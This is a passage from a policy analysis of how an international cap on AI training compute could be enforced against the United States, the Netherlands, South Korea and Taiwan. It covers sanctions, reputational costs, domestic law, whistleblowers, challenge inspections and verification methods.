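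The main difficulty would be keeping a sanctions coalition united. In 2025 the United States threatened most of its trading partners with tariffs at the same time, which gave them an unusually good reason to resist together. But Britain settled in May and the EU in August, each with its own joint document (Bruegel, 2025). Washington could try to split a sanctions coalition in the same way, by offering each member a separate exemption. Heavy penalties for leaving might hold the coalition together, but they would also discourage governments from joining.

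A simulation provides weak evidence for the same conclusion. *GPS-Bench* (2026) used language models to play 13 governments, companies and other groups in the dispute over the American chip controls of 2022. The players formed 77 coalitions, none of which included members of both the American and Chinese sides. Those in between, including ASML, TSMC, the EU and India, joined the Western bloc.

By the proposal's own account, even complete isolation may fail once a superpower believes superintelligence is within reach. A coalition would therefore have to form early, when its threat would work best but the danger would seem least urgent to its members.

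### Which supplier each state could punish

| Supplier state | Most credible punisher | Means | What weakens the threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | China | Rare earths, magnets, gallium | American retaliation, and new suppliers within a few years |
| Netherlands | United States, China | Tariffs, packaging of simple chips | EU retaliation, and damage to carmakers elsewhere |
| South Korea | United States, China | Tariffs, minerals, tourism | Both countries' need for Korean memory |
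| Taiwan | United States | Tariffs | American need for Taiwanese processors |

South Korea's experience suggests that China could win limited concessions by retaliating. In 2017 China punished South Korea for hosting an American missile defence system. Visits by Chinese tourists fell by about half, and the retailer Lotte, which had provided land for the system, closed most of its stores in China. South Korea kept the system but said it had no plans to add launchers or join a wider American missile defence network. American pressure could achieve more. In 2025 South Korea promised $350 billion of investment in return for lower American tariffs.

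China has less influence over Taiwan than one might expect from their trade. It banned Taiwanese pineapples in 2021 but kept buying Taiwanese chips because it needed them, and Taiwan's government did not change its policies. Most other countries could also do little alone against any of the four suppliers, so a country such as Kenya or Antigua would need a coalition.

### Writing trade penalties into a treaty

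According to MIRI's *Summary*, the draft lists sanctions and asset restrictions among the steps states might take against others that develop superintelligence. The list gives these penalties a legal basis but does not require anyone to impose them. The United States could also use its veto in the Executive Council to block a collective call for sanctions. Scher and colleagues expect that the council may later admit other states with leverage over AI, which would add possible vetoes.

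A compute treaty could borrow the WTO's rule that prevents a violator from vetoing its own punishment. WTO members authorise retaliation unless all of them object, including the state that asked for it. The treaty would also need a fixed schedule of penalties in place of the WTO's limit based on lost trade. For a training run above 10^24 FLOP, for example, it might let every party impose a 25% tariff on the violator's goods and stop specified mineral exports until inspectors confirmed that the violator had deleted the model. The parties would have to agree not to challenge these penalties under their other trade treaties.

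Such a clause would make retaliation faster and reduce arguments about its size, but each government would still bear the cost. China would bear most of the cost of retaliating against the United States. After signing, the United States would have a strong reason to build its own magnet plants. The parties would therefore have to review the list of goods regularly, but the United States could refuse to add new ones.

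## Reputational costs and enforcement at home

Distrusting a violator is less of a burden on a government than imposing tariffs or export bans. A government that stops believing American promises can protect itself by signing fewer agreements with Washington or asking for more in return. In principle, even a state that nobody dares to sanction could suffer for a violation this way. Its own courts, legislators, employees and voters could also act against it, and they need no leverage over trade to do so.

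### How a broken promise costs a state

In a standard account, *How International Law Works* (2008), the law professor Andrew Guzman gives three reasons why states comply with treaties: the victim may retaliate, the other parties may stop complying too, and a violation damages the state's reputation. Other states that learn of the violation consider the violator less likely to keep its next promise, so they refuse agreements they would once have accepted or insist on better terms.

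An invented example shows the size of the effect. Suppose a state's partners think there is an 80% chance that it is reliable and keeps 95% of its promises, and a 20% chance that it is opportunistic and keeps 60%. They expect it to keep any given promise with a probability of 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 88%. After one violation, the chance that the state is reliable falls to a third:

(0.8 × 0.05) / (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2 × 0.4) = 1/3

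The partners now see only a 72% chance that the state will keep its next promise. If a partner gains 10 points when the state keeps an agreement and loses 40 when the state breaks it, the expected value of signing falls from 4 points to about −4. The partner will refuse to sign unless it gets something extra, such as payment in advance or closer inspection.

The political scientist George Downs and the mathematician Michael Jones object that partners rarely judge a state as a whole. In *Reputation, Compliance, and International Law* (2002), they argue that a violation lowers trust only in agreements that are subject to the same kinds of pressure and that the violator values no more than the one it broke. The United States was behind on its United Nations dues while it paid its NATO bills, and officials at each organisation planned around its payment record with them. European governments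 could likewise dispute the banana trade with Washington while fighting beside it against Yugoslavia.

Under the first condition, breaking a compute cap would mostly damage the violator's reputation in agreements that AI competition also strains, such as those on chips, cyberattacks and weapons. The second condition depends on why the violator joined. If Washington had called the cap essential to human survival and broke it anyway, its partners could doubt almost any security promise exposed to the same competition. If it had joined reluctantly, they would learn little about its commitment to the alliances it values more.

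Downs and Jones also find that reputation usually protects strong states best, because breaking a promise to an important partner alarms more people than breaking one to a minor partner. A cap would be different because one forbidden training run endangers every party, so the violator could not cheat only the weak ones.

In *Reputational Capital and the International Criminal Court* (Opinio Juris, 2008), a reviewer of Guzman's book accepted his three reasons for compliance in general but doubted that they explain compliance with some multilateral treaties. A compute cap poses a further problem. A violator would find it hardest to get other states to agree to the next AI treaty, but a government that expects a decisive lead may not want another treaty.

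### What researchers have measured

The best evidence concerns states that leave treaties openly. In *Damaged Relations*, the political scientist Averell Schmidt (2023) studied whether other states cooperate less with a state after it leaves a treaty, using data on 2,579 multilateral treaties from 1945 to 2010. To exclude states that merely followed others out, Schmidt used the 222 cases in which a state was the first to leave, and compared how the treaty's remaining members and non-members cooperated with that state before and after its exit.

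In the seven years after a state left a treaty, the remaining members ratified 7.9% fewer agreements with it. Non-members showed no similar change, although they also knew about the exit. The effect was larger for exits that attracted more attention, and only exits from security and economic treaties reduced cooperation on other subjects.

A compute cap would be a prominent security treaty with, ideally, nearly every country as a member, so leaving it might harm a state's reputation more than leaving an average treaty would. Secret cheating might anger the other parties more than a lawful exit, but Schmidt did not study it. Even if the loss of future agreements were twice the average, the violator would still keep most of them.

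Ordinary people also distinguish between kinds of promises, though they expect foreigners not to. In a 2016 experiment, 1,098 Americans read about an invented security treaty with South Korea. Some read that South Korea had broken it by torturing prisoners, and others that it had complied. The first group was 23 percentage points less likely to expect South Korea to keep a new agreement on protecting historical artefacts in wartime. Their trust was 10 points higher if the new agreement was about tariffs. But when 1,000 South Koreans guessed what Americans would think, they expected about the same distrust over tariffs as over artefacts. Citizens may therefore press their government to comply because they overestimate how much a violation would damage their country's reputation abroad.

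Countries sometimes lose funding after they are publicly condemned. *The Cost of Shame* (Lebovic and Voeten, 2009) examined aid to countries after the UN Commission on Human Rights passed resolutions against them. The World Bank and other multilateral lenders committed substantially less money to these countries, but the total aid that governments gave directly did not change. The resolutions gave the lenders political cover for a decision they might not have made alone.

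Lenders have little power to make the supplier states comply with a compute cap. None of these states depends on development loans. Taiwan is not a member of the World Bank, and the United States is the bank's largest shareholder. The United States does borrow heavily from private investors, and a sharp fall in the price of its bonds helped persuade Trump to pause most of the new tariffs in April 2025. But those investors were worried about the economy, and they might welcome a forbidden training run that promised higher profits.

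### What the United States has paid

In the 1980s the United States armed the Contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing government, and the CIA mined Nicaraguan harbours. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN's court for disputes between states. After the court accepted the case, the United States stopped taking part, and in 1985 it ended its general acceptance of the court's jurisdiction. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the court held that the United States had broken international law and owed Nicaragua compensation.

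The UN Charter lets the winner of such a case ask the Security Council to enforce the judgment. Nicaragua did so in October 1986. Eleven of the council's 15 members supported the resolution, but the United States vetoed it. The General Assembly then called for compliance by 94 votes to 3, but it cannot compel a state to comply. In 1991 a new Nicaraguan government, which wanted American aid, dropped the case. The United States never paid the compensation.

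Leaving the court's jurisdiction also became easier with practice. According to *Strong States' Noncompliance, Absence, and Self-Interest*, when the Trump administration withdrew in 2018 from another agreement that gave the court jurisdiction, national security adviser John Bolton justified the move by citing similar exits under Presidents Reagan and Bush.

The 2015 nuclear deal limited Iran's uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. Trump withdrew the United States from it in May 2018, although inspectors had found Iran in compliance. The reactions fit Schmidt's results. Iran's president said the withdrawal had destroyed mutual trust, and the other parties recommitted to the deal. Japan and Australia, which were not parties, responded mildly.

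Leaving the Iran nuclear deal had little economic cost for the United States. European governments set up a company, INSTEX, so that firms could trade with Iran without dollars, but it completed only one transaction, for medical goods, before they closed it in 2023. Most large European companies left Iran because they feared losing the American market.

The diplomatic damage was greater. Iran began to exceed the deal's limits in 2019, and by 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, close to weapons grade. When the Biden administration tried to revive the deal, Iran demanded a guarantee that no later president would leave again, which Biden could not give. Other disputes also held up the talks, so it is unclear how much of their failure was due to lost trust. Still, the demand was the kind of harder bargaining that reputation theory predicts.

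The latest exits are too recent for a study that follows states for seven years. In January 2025 Trump began to withdraw from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization, and a year later he announced plans to leave 66 more international bodies. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2026), in *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?*, report that only a handful of the 66 are among the about 90 formal intergovernmental organisations the United States belongs to.

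Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas conclude that leaving an international organisation damages a state's reputation as a reliable partner, but they also describe exit as a bargaining tool. In 2018, the United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union, won lower costs and stayed. About half the states that leave an organisation later return. The United States has left UNESCO, the UN's cultural agency, twice and come back twice, and a third exit takes effect on December 31, 2026. Other members have good reason to welcome back a country that pays a large share of the budget, which reduces the penalty for leaving.

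So far, other countries have mostly carried on without the United States. According to Inside Climate News' *Climate Cooperation Will Suffer as the U.S. Disengages From International Commitments*, Germany's environment minister called the American exit from the UN climate framework disappointing but expected, and pointed to new alliances on carbon markets. The political scientist Sabrina Arias finds that public support abroad for international agreements largely survives an American exit, and thinks a wave of departures is unlikely. Argentina did follow the United States out of the World Health Organization. This resilience is good news for climate policy, but a compute cap could not simply continue without the country that has most of the world's AI chips.

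### The order of June 2026

On June 12, 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users, including foreign nationals inside the United States, from its best models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not easily sort the users of a shared cloud service by nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic's top models*. The company believed the government was worried about a published method of getting past Fable 5's safeguards. It told users the directive gave no specific details of the security concern (AsiaOne's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access*, 2026).

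The order covered close allies, including Canada, France, Germany, Britain, Italy and Japan. It tested how partners react when Washington suddenly withdraws something they rely on, though it broke no treaty. A week later, The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026) reported that French and German intelligence agencies were working with European companies.

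This is weak evidence that the order itself drove customers away. Intelligence agencies seldom choose a supplier within a week, so they had probably started looking earlier. Users who wanted a comparable model at once would mostly have had to turn to other American companies, which the same government could also restrict. The restriction also ended after less than three weeks, before most customers could have switched. A longer restriction would have given European governments more reason to fund their own models, and those models would in time have reduced American influence.

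For enforcement at home, the speed of the US order matters more than the European response. The government stopped the use of a leading company's best models within a day, so it could probably stop a forbidden training run by an American company just as fast. The difficulty is that the president might not want to stop it.

### A treaty without a statute

A treaty binds a country in its dealings with other countries, but domestic law determines whether the country's own courts can enforce it, as the US Supreme Court made clear in *Medellín v. Texas* (2008).

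José Medellín, a Mexican citizen, was on death row in Texas for taking part in the murder of two teenage girls. The police had not told him that he could contact his consulate, as the Vienna Convention on Consular Relations requires. In 2004 the International Court of Justice ruled that the United States must review his case and those of 50 other Mexicans. President George W. Bush told state courts to comply, but Texas refused.

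The Supreme Court sided with Texas by six votes to three. It accepted that the ruling bound the United States internationally, but held that American courts did not have to apply it. Each member of the UN "undertakes to comply" with the international court's decisions under the UN Charter, and the justices read those words as a promise that the government and Congress would act in future. Congress had passed no law to carry out such rulings, and the president could not create one alone. Texas executed Medellín in August 2008.

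A compute cap with similar wording would have the same weakness. If a treaty obliged the United States to prevent training runs above 10^24 FLOP but Congress passed no statute, a judge might have no power to stop a company from starting such a run. Congress filled a similar gap in 1998 with a statute that made it a crime for people in the United States to develop or possess chemical weapons, as the Chemical Weapons Convention requires. A compute statute could likewise punish forbidden runs, require licences for smaller ones and let courts order a data centre to stop.

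Such a law would work best against a company that acted without the government's approval. If the government itself ordered the run, the prosecutors would answer to the president. Private plaintiffs would have to show that the run injured them personally, and the government could ask a judge to dismiss the case to protect state secrets.

### What Congress can do

The war in Nicaragua shows the strength and the limits of a statute. In 1984 Congress banned American support for the Contras. White House officials evaded the ban, partly with money from secret arms sales to Iran. After the scheme became public in November 1986, an independent counsel charged 14 people. For the officials involved, breaking an American statute had far worse consequences than breaking international law in the same war. But the ban had not stopped the money, and President George H. W. Bush later pardoned six of those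 charged.

Congress has less control over a president who leaves a treaty openly. When Jimmy Carter ended the American defence treaty with Taiwan, several members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court threw the case out in *Goldwater v. Carter* (1979). Presidents have since ended other treaties without a vote in Congress, including the INF Treaty. But a 2023 law forbids the president to leave NATO without the consent of two-thirds of the Senate or an act of Congress. Congress could write the same rule for a compute cap, though nobody has tested the NATO law in court.

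### Whistleblowers

None of these bodies can act on a secret violation until somebody, perhaps a foreign inspector or an employee, reveals it. Scher and colleagues list whistleblowers among the ways to find hidden chips. They also want to use whistleblowers and interviews to check compliance with the draft's ban on research towards superintelligence. Insiders are especially important for checking that ban because better algorithms, unlike data centres, can't be seen by satellite.

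In 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the National Security Agency, showed how much one insider can change by giving journalists documents about the agency's secret collection of Americans' phone records. In 2015 a federal appeals court found that the programme had no basis in law, and Congress ended it in that form. But this took two years, and Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 to avoid prosecution.

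An engineer who saw a forbidden run would face a similar choice. A 2025 California law protects some employees of large AI developers who report catastrophic risks, but it could not protect someone who passed classified information to Chinese inspectors. A whistleblower clause in a treaty would therefore need a federal statute making such reports legal. Even then, an employee might reasonably doubt this protection, since a government secretly breaking the treaty might also break its promise to whistleblowers.

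### Voters

American opinion favours restraint. In a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). About eight in ten wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). Just under half considered competition with China highly important.

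Ortutay and Sanders also report that 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but few thought either party would handle it better. A voter who wants slower development therefore has no obvious party to support. These answers also concern AI in general, and support for a cap might fall if a president argued that China was cheating and the United States had to respond. Arias finds that a president's announcement of a withdrawal mainly influences the president's own supporters, so those voters might well accept the decision.

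Elections also come at fixed times, often long after a forbidden training run would have finished. Voters are more useful as a deterrent before a violation, when a president is deciding whether cheating is worth the risk of a scandal. A president who cannot seek re-election, like Trump, has less to fear from them.

### The four supplier states compared

| State | Force of a treaty in domestic courts | Whistleblowers in private companies |
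|---|---|---|
| United States | Often none without a statute | Protection varies by state and subject |
| Netherlands | Suitable provisions apply directly and override Dutch statutes | A 2023 law, based on EU rules, protects them |
| South Korea | Same force as a statute | A 2011 law protects reports about breaches of listed statutes |
| Taiwan | Same force as a statute once the legislature approves | A law in force since 2025 covers mainly public bodies |

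Dutch courts offer the strongest legal check. In 2019 the Dutch Supreme Court ordered the government to cut greenhouse gas emissions by at least 25% from their 1990 level by the end of 2020, relying on the European Convention on Human Rights. Citizens could sue to enforce a compute cap in a similar way if its text were precise enough for a judge to apply directly. The Dutch government also needs parliament's approval to leave a treaty.

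South Korea has shown that it can remove a president who breaks the law. After Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law in December 2024, lawmakers voted it down within hours and soon impeached him, and the Constitutional Court removed him from office in April 2025. But those events were public, and a secret training run at Samsung or in a military laboratory would be harder to uncover. South Korean law would protect people who reported violations of a compute statute only if the government added that statute to the list of laws covered by whistleblower protection.

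If Taiwan could not join the treaty, it would have to enforce the cap entirely through its own law. It did this in 2009 with the UN's two main human rights covenants, giving them the force of domestic law although the UN would not accept its ratification. Public pressure can also be strong. In 2014 protesters occupied the legislature for more than three weeks to oppose a trade agreement with China, and Taiwan never ratified it. Enforcement would be weaker in private industry, where an engineer at TSMC who reported a violation would have less protection than a civil servant.

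Taiwan and South Korea also have more to lose abroad than the United States does. Downs and Jones expect small states to suffer quite large reputational penalties for their own violations. Both countries need customers to trust their chipmakers and the United States to trust their governments.

Of the four states, the United States is the hardest to punish from abroad, and a treaty has the least force in its courts. Congress could fix much of the second problem by passing a compute statute that protects whistleblowers and bars withdrawal from the treaty without congressional consent. The other parties could refuse to let the cap take effect until the statute passed. They could not stop a later Congress from repealing it, but the repeal would be public, so they would have warning before any training above the cap began.

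## International inspection of supplier states

Unlike a vote in Congress, a training run in an unmarked building is not public. States usually respond to the risk of secret violations with inspections, which require access but no power over the violator's trade.

### What inspection can and cannot do

Inspection imposes no penalty itself, but it deters violations because every response discussed so far, from China resuming training to a scandal at home, can begin only once somebody knows about them. In the repeated game described earlier, better inspection raises q, the chance of detection.

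Early inspection can also give other states time to respond. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, warns that detecting a run only after the developer has trained and copied the model provides information but comes too late to serve as a warning. A hidden cluster of 1,000 H100-equivalents needs about 29 days to reach 10^24 FLOP, so inspectors who arrive in the second week can still stop the run before it gets there.

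Inspections can also clear a state that has been falsely accused. In 1993 American officials accused a Chinese cargo ship, the Yinhe, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The ship drifted at sea for weeks until Saudi and Chinese inspectors, with American advisers, searched it in the port of Dammam and found no such ingredients. The United States dropped the accusation but did not apologise. A false report of a secret data centre could do far more damage, because the MIRI draft lets parties attack AI hardware on credible evidence of a serious violation.

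Inspection does not prevent open violations. If an American president announced a forbidden training run, inspectors could only confirm it. Scher and colleagues accept that their methods for finding secret violations do not prevent open ones. North Korea expelled inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, at the end of 2002. The reason was easy to guess, but North Korea was still able to test a nuclear bomb less than four years later.

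### A challenge inspection under the MIRI draft

A challenge inspection is a visit at short notice to a suspected site, at another party's request. Suppose China has evidence of 5,000 undeclared H100-equivalents in a warehouse in Texas. Under the MIRI draft, the case would go through five steps:

1. China asks the treaty's Executive Council for an inspection.
2. The council, whose only members at first are the United States and China, must approve it by consensus.
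3. The United States must open the warehouse within 24 hours of the council's call. In the meantime, foreign officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave it.
4. Inspectors whom both countries have accepted enter the site. They tell the council only what bears on the treaty.
5. The council decides, again by consensus, whether the United States broke the treaty.

The United States votes at the second and fifth steps, and the draft does not require an accused member to abstain. The United States could therefore block an inspection of its own sites. If it let the inspectors in and they found the chips, it could still block the finding, which would prevent any penalty from the council. China could do the same if it were accused. South Korea and the Netherlands would have no vote on inspections of their own sites.

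Scher and colleagues gave the United States and China a veto because no AI agreement is viable without both of them. Using the veto would also have a drawback, because China would learn something from an American refusal. It wouldn't learn much, since the warehouse might hold a military secret unrelated to AI.

Even without a veto, the procedure might be too slow. An accuser that files a complaint first must allow five days for an explanation, and the accused state then has another day to open the site. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100-equivalents reach 10^24 FLOP in 5.9 days, just before the site has to open. China could avoid most of that delay by requesting an inspection immediately.

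The draft also allows at most 20 challenge inspections a year in one country, unless the council agrees to change the number, so inspectors would need good tips about where to look. If the chips were in one of 1,000 similar buildings, 20 random visits would have a 2% chance of finding them. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres worldwide that could each power at least 100 H100-equivalents.

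### Permanent inspectors and national intelligence

Even if Washington blocked every challenge inspection, the draft treaty's routine monitoring would still apply. Every declared cluster is subject to continuous checks, which can include resident inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and measurements of power use and network traffic. If the treaty's technical body cannot tell what the chips are doing, their owner must switch them off. These checks matter because states compile the chip register themselves, and *Verification of Frontier AI* (United Nations, 2025) points out that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

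Permanent monitoring has a long record. According to Scher and colleagues, the IAEA runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and has over 23,000 seals on nuclear material and equipment. The INF Treaty let American inspectors live beside a Soviet missile plant at Votkinsk for 13 years, where they could weigh departing vehicles and X-ray some of them. Soviet and later Russian inspectors did the same outside a plant in Utah. A compute cap would require the United States to go further and let a rival's inspectors inside sensitive factories.

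The American veto also covers this system, because either council member can overrule the technical body's choice of monitoring methods. The draft also allows foreigners less physical access to sensitive sites. This makes the treaty easier for armies and intelligence agencies to accept, but a government that planned to cheat would probably do it at one of those sites.

At an ordinary declared site, a violator would have to deceive the inspectors or expel them. Expelling them would alert the other parties the same day, but the warning would be short, since Colossus 2 could finish a 10^26 FLOP run in 2.6 days.

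For undeclared sites, the two powers would rely mostly on their own spies and satellites. The draft requires the technical body to pass everything it learns to both governments unfiltered, and it forbids parties to interfere with each other's satellites or hide activities from them. If Chinese intelligence concluded that there was an undeclared site in Texas, no council member could veto that conclusion, and China could suspend its own obligations without a formal finding.

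Other countries would be harder to convince. In February 2003 the United States told the UN Security Council that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, although UN inspectors in Iraq had found no stockpiles. After the invasion, American teams found none either. A Dutch or Kenyan government that had to choose between a Chinese accusation and an American denial would want to hear from a neutral inspector, but the veto could prevent that inspector from entering the warehouse.

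### The Chemical Weapons Convention

Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention handles the same problem by requiring a vote to stop an inspection rather than to start one. Any party may demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another party's territory. The inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the 41-member Executive Council, or 31 members, vote within 12 hours to stop it as frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention. Neither the accuser nor the accused may vote.

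The accused state cannot reject individual inspectors once it has received notice of their visit. It can protect secrets through "managed access", for example by covering equipment or letting inspectors into only a random selection of rooms. It may also delay their entry for up to 108 hours after they reach the country, compared with 24 hours in the MIRI draft. After the inspection, the votes of 28 council members are enough to find a violation.

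No state has requested a challenge inspection since the Chemical Weapons Convention took effect in 1997. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which enforces the convention, still has to keep a team ready. *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (OPCW, 2025) covers that duty. Governments have been wary of provoking a request in return, and they also worry that an inspection that finds nothing would clear a guilty state.

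Syria would have been an obvious target for a challenge inspection. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, yet a gas attack on the town of Douma killed about 43 people in April 2018. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Greengarden, 2020) still described such a request as uncharted territory.

The OPCW kept investigating Syria by other means, but it made most of its progress after Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024. In January 2026 a team visited a military base and found undeclared items, some of which might count as chemical weapons, according to OPCW (2026). In May the OPCW announced that a search had found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets (AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria*, 2026). The new authorities supported both visits. Syria, a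 much weaker state than any of the chip suppliers, had hidden bombs for more than a decade from inspectors who already suspected it.

The American record is better, though it shows how much leeway a powerful state gets. The United States declared about 28,000 tonnes of chemical weapons and had to destroy them all by April 2007. The other parties to the Chemical Weapons Convention extended the deadline to April 2012, by which time it had destroyed about 90%. In 2011 the parties agreed to let the work continue past the deadline in return for extra reports, with only Iran voting against. The United States finished in July 2023, 11 years after the extended deadline, and nobody imposed a penalty. Russia also missed the 2012 deadline and finished in 2017.

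OPCW inspectors monitored the United States throughout the destruction of its chemical weapons, so the other parties could see that safety problems and local opposition to incinerators were causing the delay. In that respect, inspection succeeded. But old shells in a guarded bunker do little harm during a delay, whereas if the United States were 11 years late in giving up AI chips, it could use them the whole time.

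The 1998 US law that carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, and it forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. No president has had to use the power to refuse, because nobody has demanded a challenge inspection. A compute statute could easily contain the same national security exception.

### What inspectors could check in each supplier state

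Koopmanschap and Barten divide verification into three jobs: watching chips inspectors already know about, following new chips from the factory, and finding hidden ones. The smaller supplier states matter mainly for following new chips, and the United States for the other two jobs.

| State | What inspectors would check | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Every EUV machine that leaves ASML | Trade secrets |
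| Taiwan | Wafers, finished processors and packaging | Treaty status, and secrecy about customers' designs |
| South Korea | High-bandwidth memory, and processors at Samsung | Trade secrets |
| United States | Training runs, and chips in data centres | Hidden and military sites |

Dutch shipments would be the easiest to check. ASML sold only 44 EUV machines in 2024, and each is about as large as a bus.

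Comparing records from Taiwan and South Korea could expose false figures in either place. An H100 uses five stacks of high-bandwidth memory, so 100,000 unreported chips would need 500,000 unreported stacks. If Korean factories reported shipping many more stacks than Taiwanese packaging plants reported using, inspectors would know that somebody was making unreported chips. The check would be weaker for Samsung, which makes both memory and processors.

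Such comparisons would not find chips that reached American buyers before the treaty began. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this third job to fail first if the cap is tightened, since smaller clusters look more like ordinary buildings. The 10-megawatt limit for satellite detection comes from a single test, which missed all four data centres below that size in its sample. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of cooling units as a hospital or a supermarket, and a hundred H100-equivalents fit in a 12-metre container.

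These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. A state that does try can close its airspace to surveillance aircraft and withhold electricity records, and Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents in that case. Their analysis does not cover how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. On this evidence, inspection would work much better against the three smaller suppliers than against the United States, which has most of the existing chips.

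### Which methods are ready

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, November 24, 2026) distinguishes verification based on oversight, on proof and on infrastructure. The paper, by researchers from China and several other countries, describes some of these mechanisms as more mature than others and calls for more testing with governments and companies.

Resident inspectors fit most naturally under oversight and are the most mature option. Scher and Thiergart think governments could start physically inspecting data centres immediately, but that the vast majority of the methods they surveyed need years of research first.

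| Method | How it works | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | People count chips, fit seals and install cameras | Usable now |
| Production tracking | Inspectors follow machines, memory and chips from the factory | Feasible now, given access |
| Satellite images | Analysts look for large cooling systems | Reliable only above about 10,000 H100-equivalents |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Users can run finished models, but the groups cannot train one together | Needs minor changes to existing equipment |
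| Repeating part of a declared run | Inspectors check that the results match | Needs a data centre that both sides trust |
| Secure processor beside each chip | It records or limits what the chip does | One design might take under two years to develop |
| Cryptographic proof | The owner proves what ran without revealing the data | Still in research |

Slow links hinder training because chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large updates. They still allow the use of a finished model, which mostly sends and receives text. Secure processors could also lock chips, which the next section covers.

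Cryptographic proof could help with the hardest political problem, that inspectors may also be spies. One party can run agreed code on its private data, and the other can verify the result without seeing the data, according to Lawfare. But a proof about one cluster does not reveal another that its owner never declared. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) therefore proposes six overlapping layers of verification, some of which rely on people, such as whistleblowers, instead of hardware.

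Concerns about secrecy could defeat inspections even if the technology is good. Inspectors who measure a cluster's output may also learn how fast the country can assemble computing power and which sites do military work. Daley describes a vicious circle in which fear of spying makes a government restrict access, the remaining uncertainty leads its rival to demand more access, and the new demands increase the fear. In early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests and the United States wanted seven, though neither number came from seismologists. Talks on the full ban failed, and that year's treaty left out underground tests, the kind that needed inspectors. The MIRI draft also describes its limit of 20 as a best guess.

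More optimistically, Baker (2023) concludes in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* that AI verification could become about as manageable as nuclear verification was, if governments prepare. They would need secure and affordable ways to check hardware without exposing secrets, and a partial inspection system they could expand quickly once they had the political will. The Washington think tank IFP wants the United States to use its new AI dialogue with China to begin that work.

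### Taiwan as a precedent

Taiwan's government lost China's seat at the United Nations in 1971 and has been able to join few treaties since. It joined the WTO in 2002 as a separate customs territory. It cannot join the Chemical Weapons Convention, and although it says it follows the convention's rules, members may not sell it the most tightly controlled chemicals.

The IAEA inspects Taiwan's nuclear sites under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States. The arrangement remained in place after the agency recognized Beijing and after the United States ended formal relations with Taipei in 1979. Scher and colleagues suggest a similar agreement for AI chips.

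Copying the nuclear agreement would raise two problems that the agreement itself avoids. The MIRI draft relies heavily on American and Chinese inspectors, and no Taiwanese government is likely to let Chinese officials into TSMC's plants. The technical body would have to send staff from other countries. The draft also requires "the nation in which the site is present" to grant access, and Beijing claims that Taiwan is part of China. A separate agreement would have to require the authorities in Taipei to grant access without settling whose territory Taiwan is.

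Relying on the United States as guarantor is a further weakness. In the nuclear case, it wanted Taiwan to comply and had the power to insist. But if TSMC secretly sent processors to an undeclared American site, the United States would be taking part in the violation. The nuclear arrangement also failed to stop Taiwan's covert weapons research, which ended only after an informant exposed it.

### Voting rules

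Existing treaties offer several alternatives to a veto:

| Rule | Example | What an accused state needs to stop an inspection |
|---|---|---|
| Consensus | MIRI draft | Its own vote, if it sits on the council |
| Majority to approve | Nuclear test ban treaty of 1996, not in force: 30 of 51 votes | 22 members that do not vote yes |
| Majority to stop | Chemical Weapons Convention: 31 of 41 votes | 31 members that vote no |
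| No vote | New START, a US-Russian nuclear treaty: up to 18 inspections a year | Nothing, but it can openly refuse |

The rules differ most in how they treat abstentions. If an inspection of an American site needs majority approval, governments that are afraid to offend Washington help the United States by abstaining. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention's rule, an inspection goes ahead unless a majority votes to stop it, so abstentions help the accuser. South Korea could then let an inspection proceed without voting against the United States, which protects it. For a cap that must bind the United States, the convention's rule is clearly better than an ordinary majority.

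The United States might reject any council that its rivals could use to harass it. An annual quota of visits that need no vote would limit harassment, because an accuser that wastes its visits runs out of them. The MIRI draft already has a quota of 20 visits, so the United States and China could keep it and drop the requirement for consensus.

The process for finding a violation is harder to fix. If a council of two excluded the accused, the accuser would judge its own case. The council would need more members, or the treaty would need an independent panel. A larger body can decide without agreement among the great powers. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA's 35-member board voted 19 to 3, with 11 abstentions, to find Iran in breach of its nuclear obligations, although China and Russia voted against.

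Even when a treaty grants an automatic right of inspection, inspectors still need the host state to admit them. In August 2022 Russia stopped admitting American inspectors under New START, and in January 2023 the United States declared Russia in violation. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty the next month, and the inspections never resumed.

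## Disabling chips a violator already holds

A government that turns inspectors away can keep its data centres running even under an embargo on new chips. To halt a forbidden training run in a supplier state, the other parties need a way to stop the chips that state already has. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation among its monitoring methods, and the Executive Council could use it to disable chips if nobody can verify what they are being used for. But the council acts by consensus, so the United States could veto the shutdown of its own clusters.

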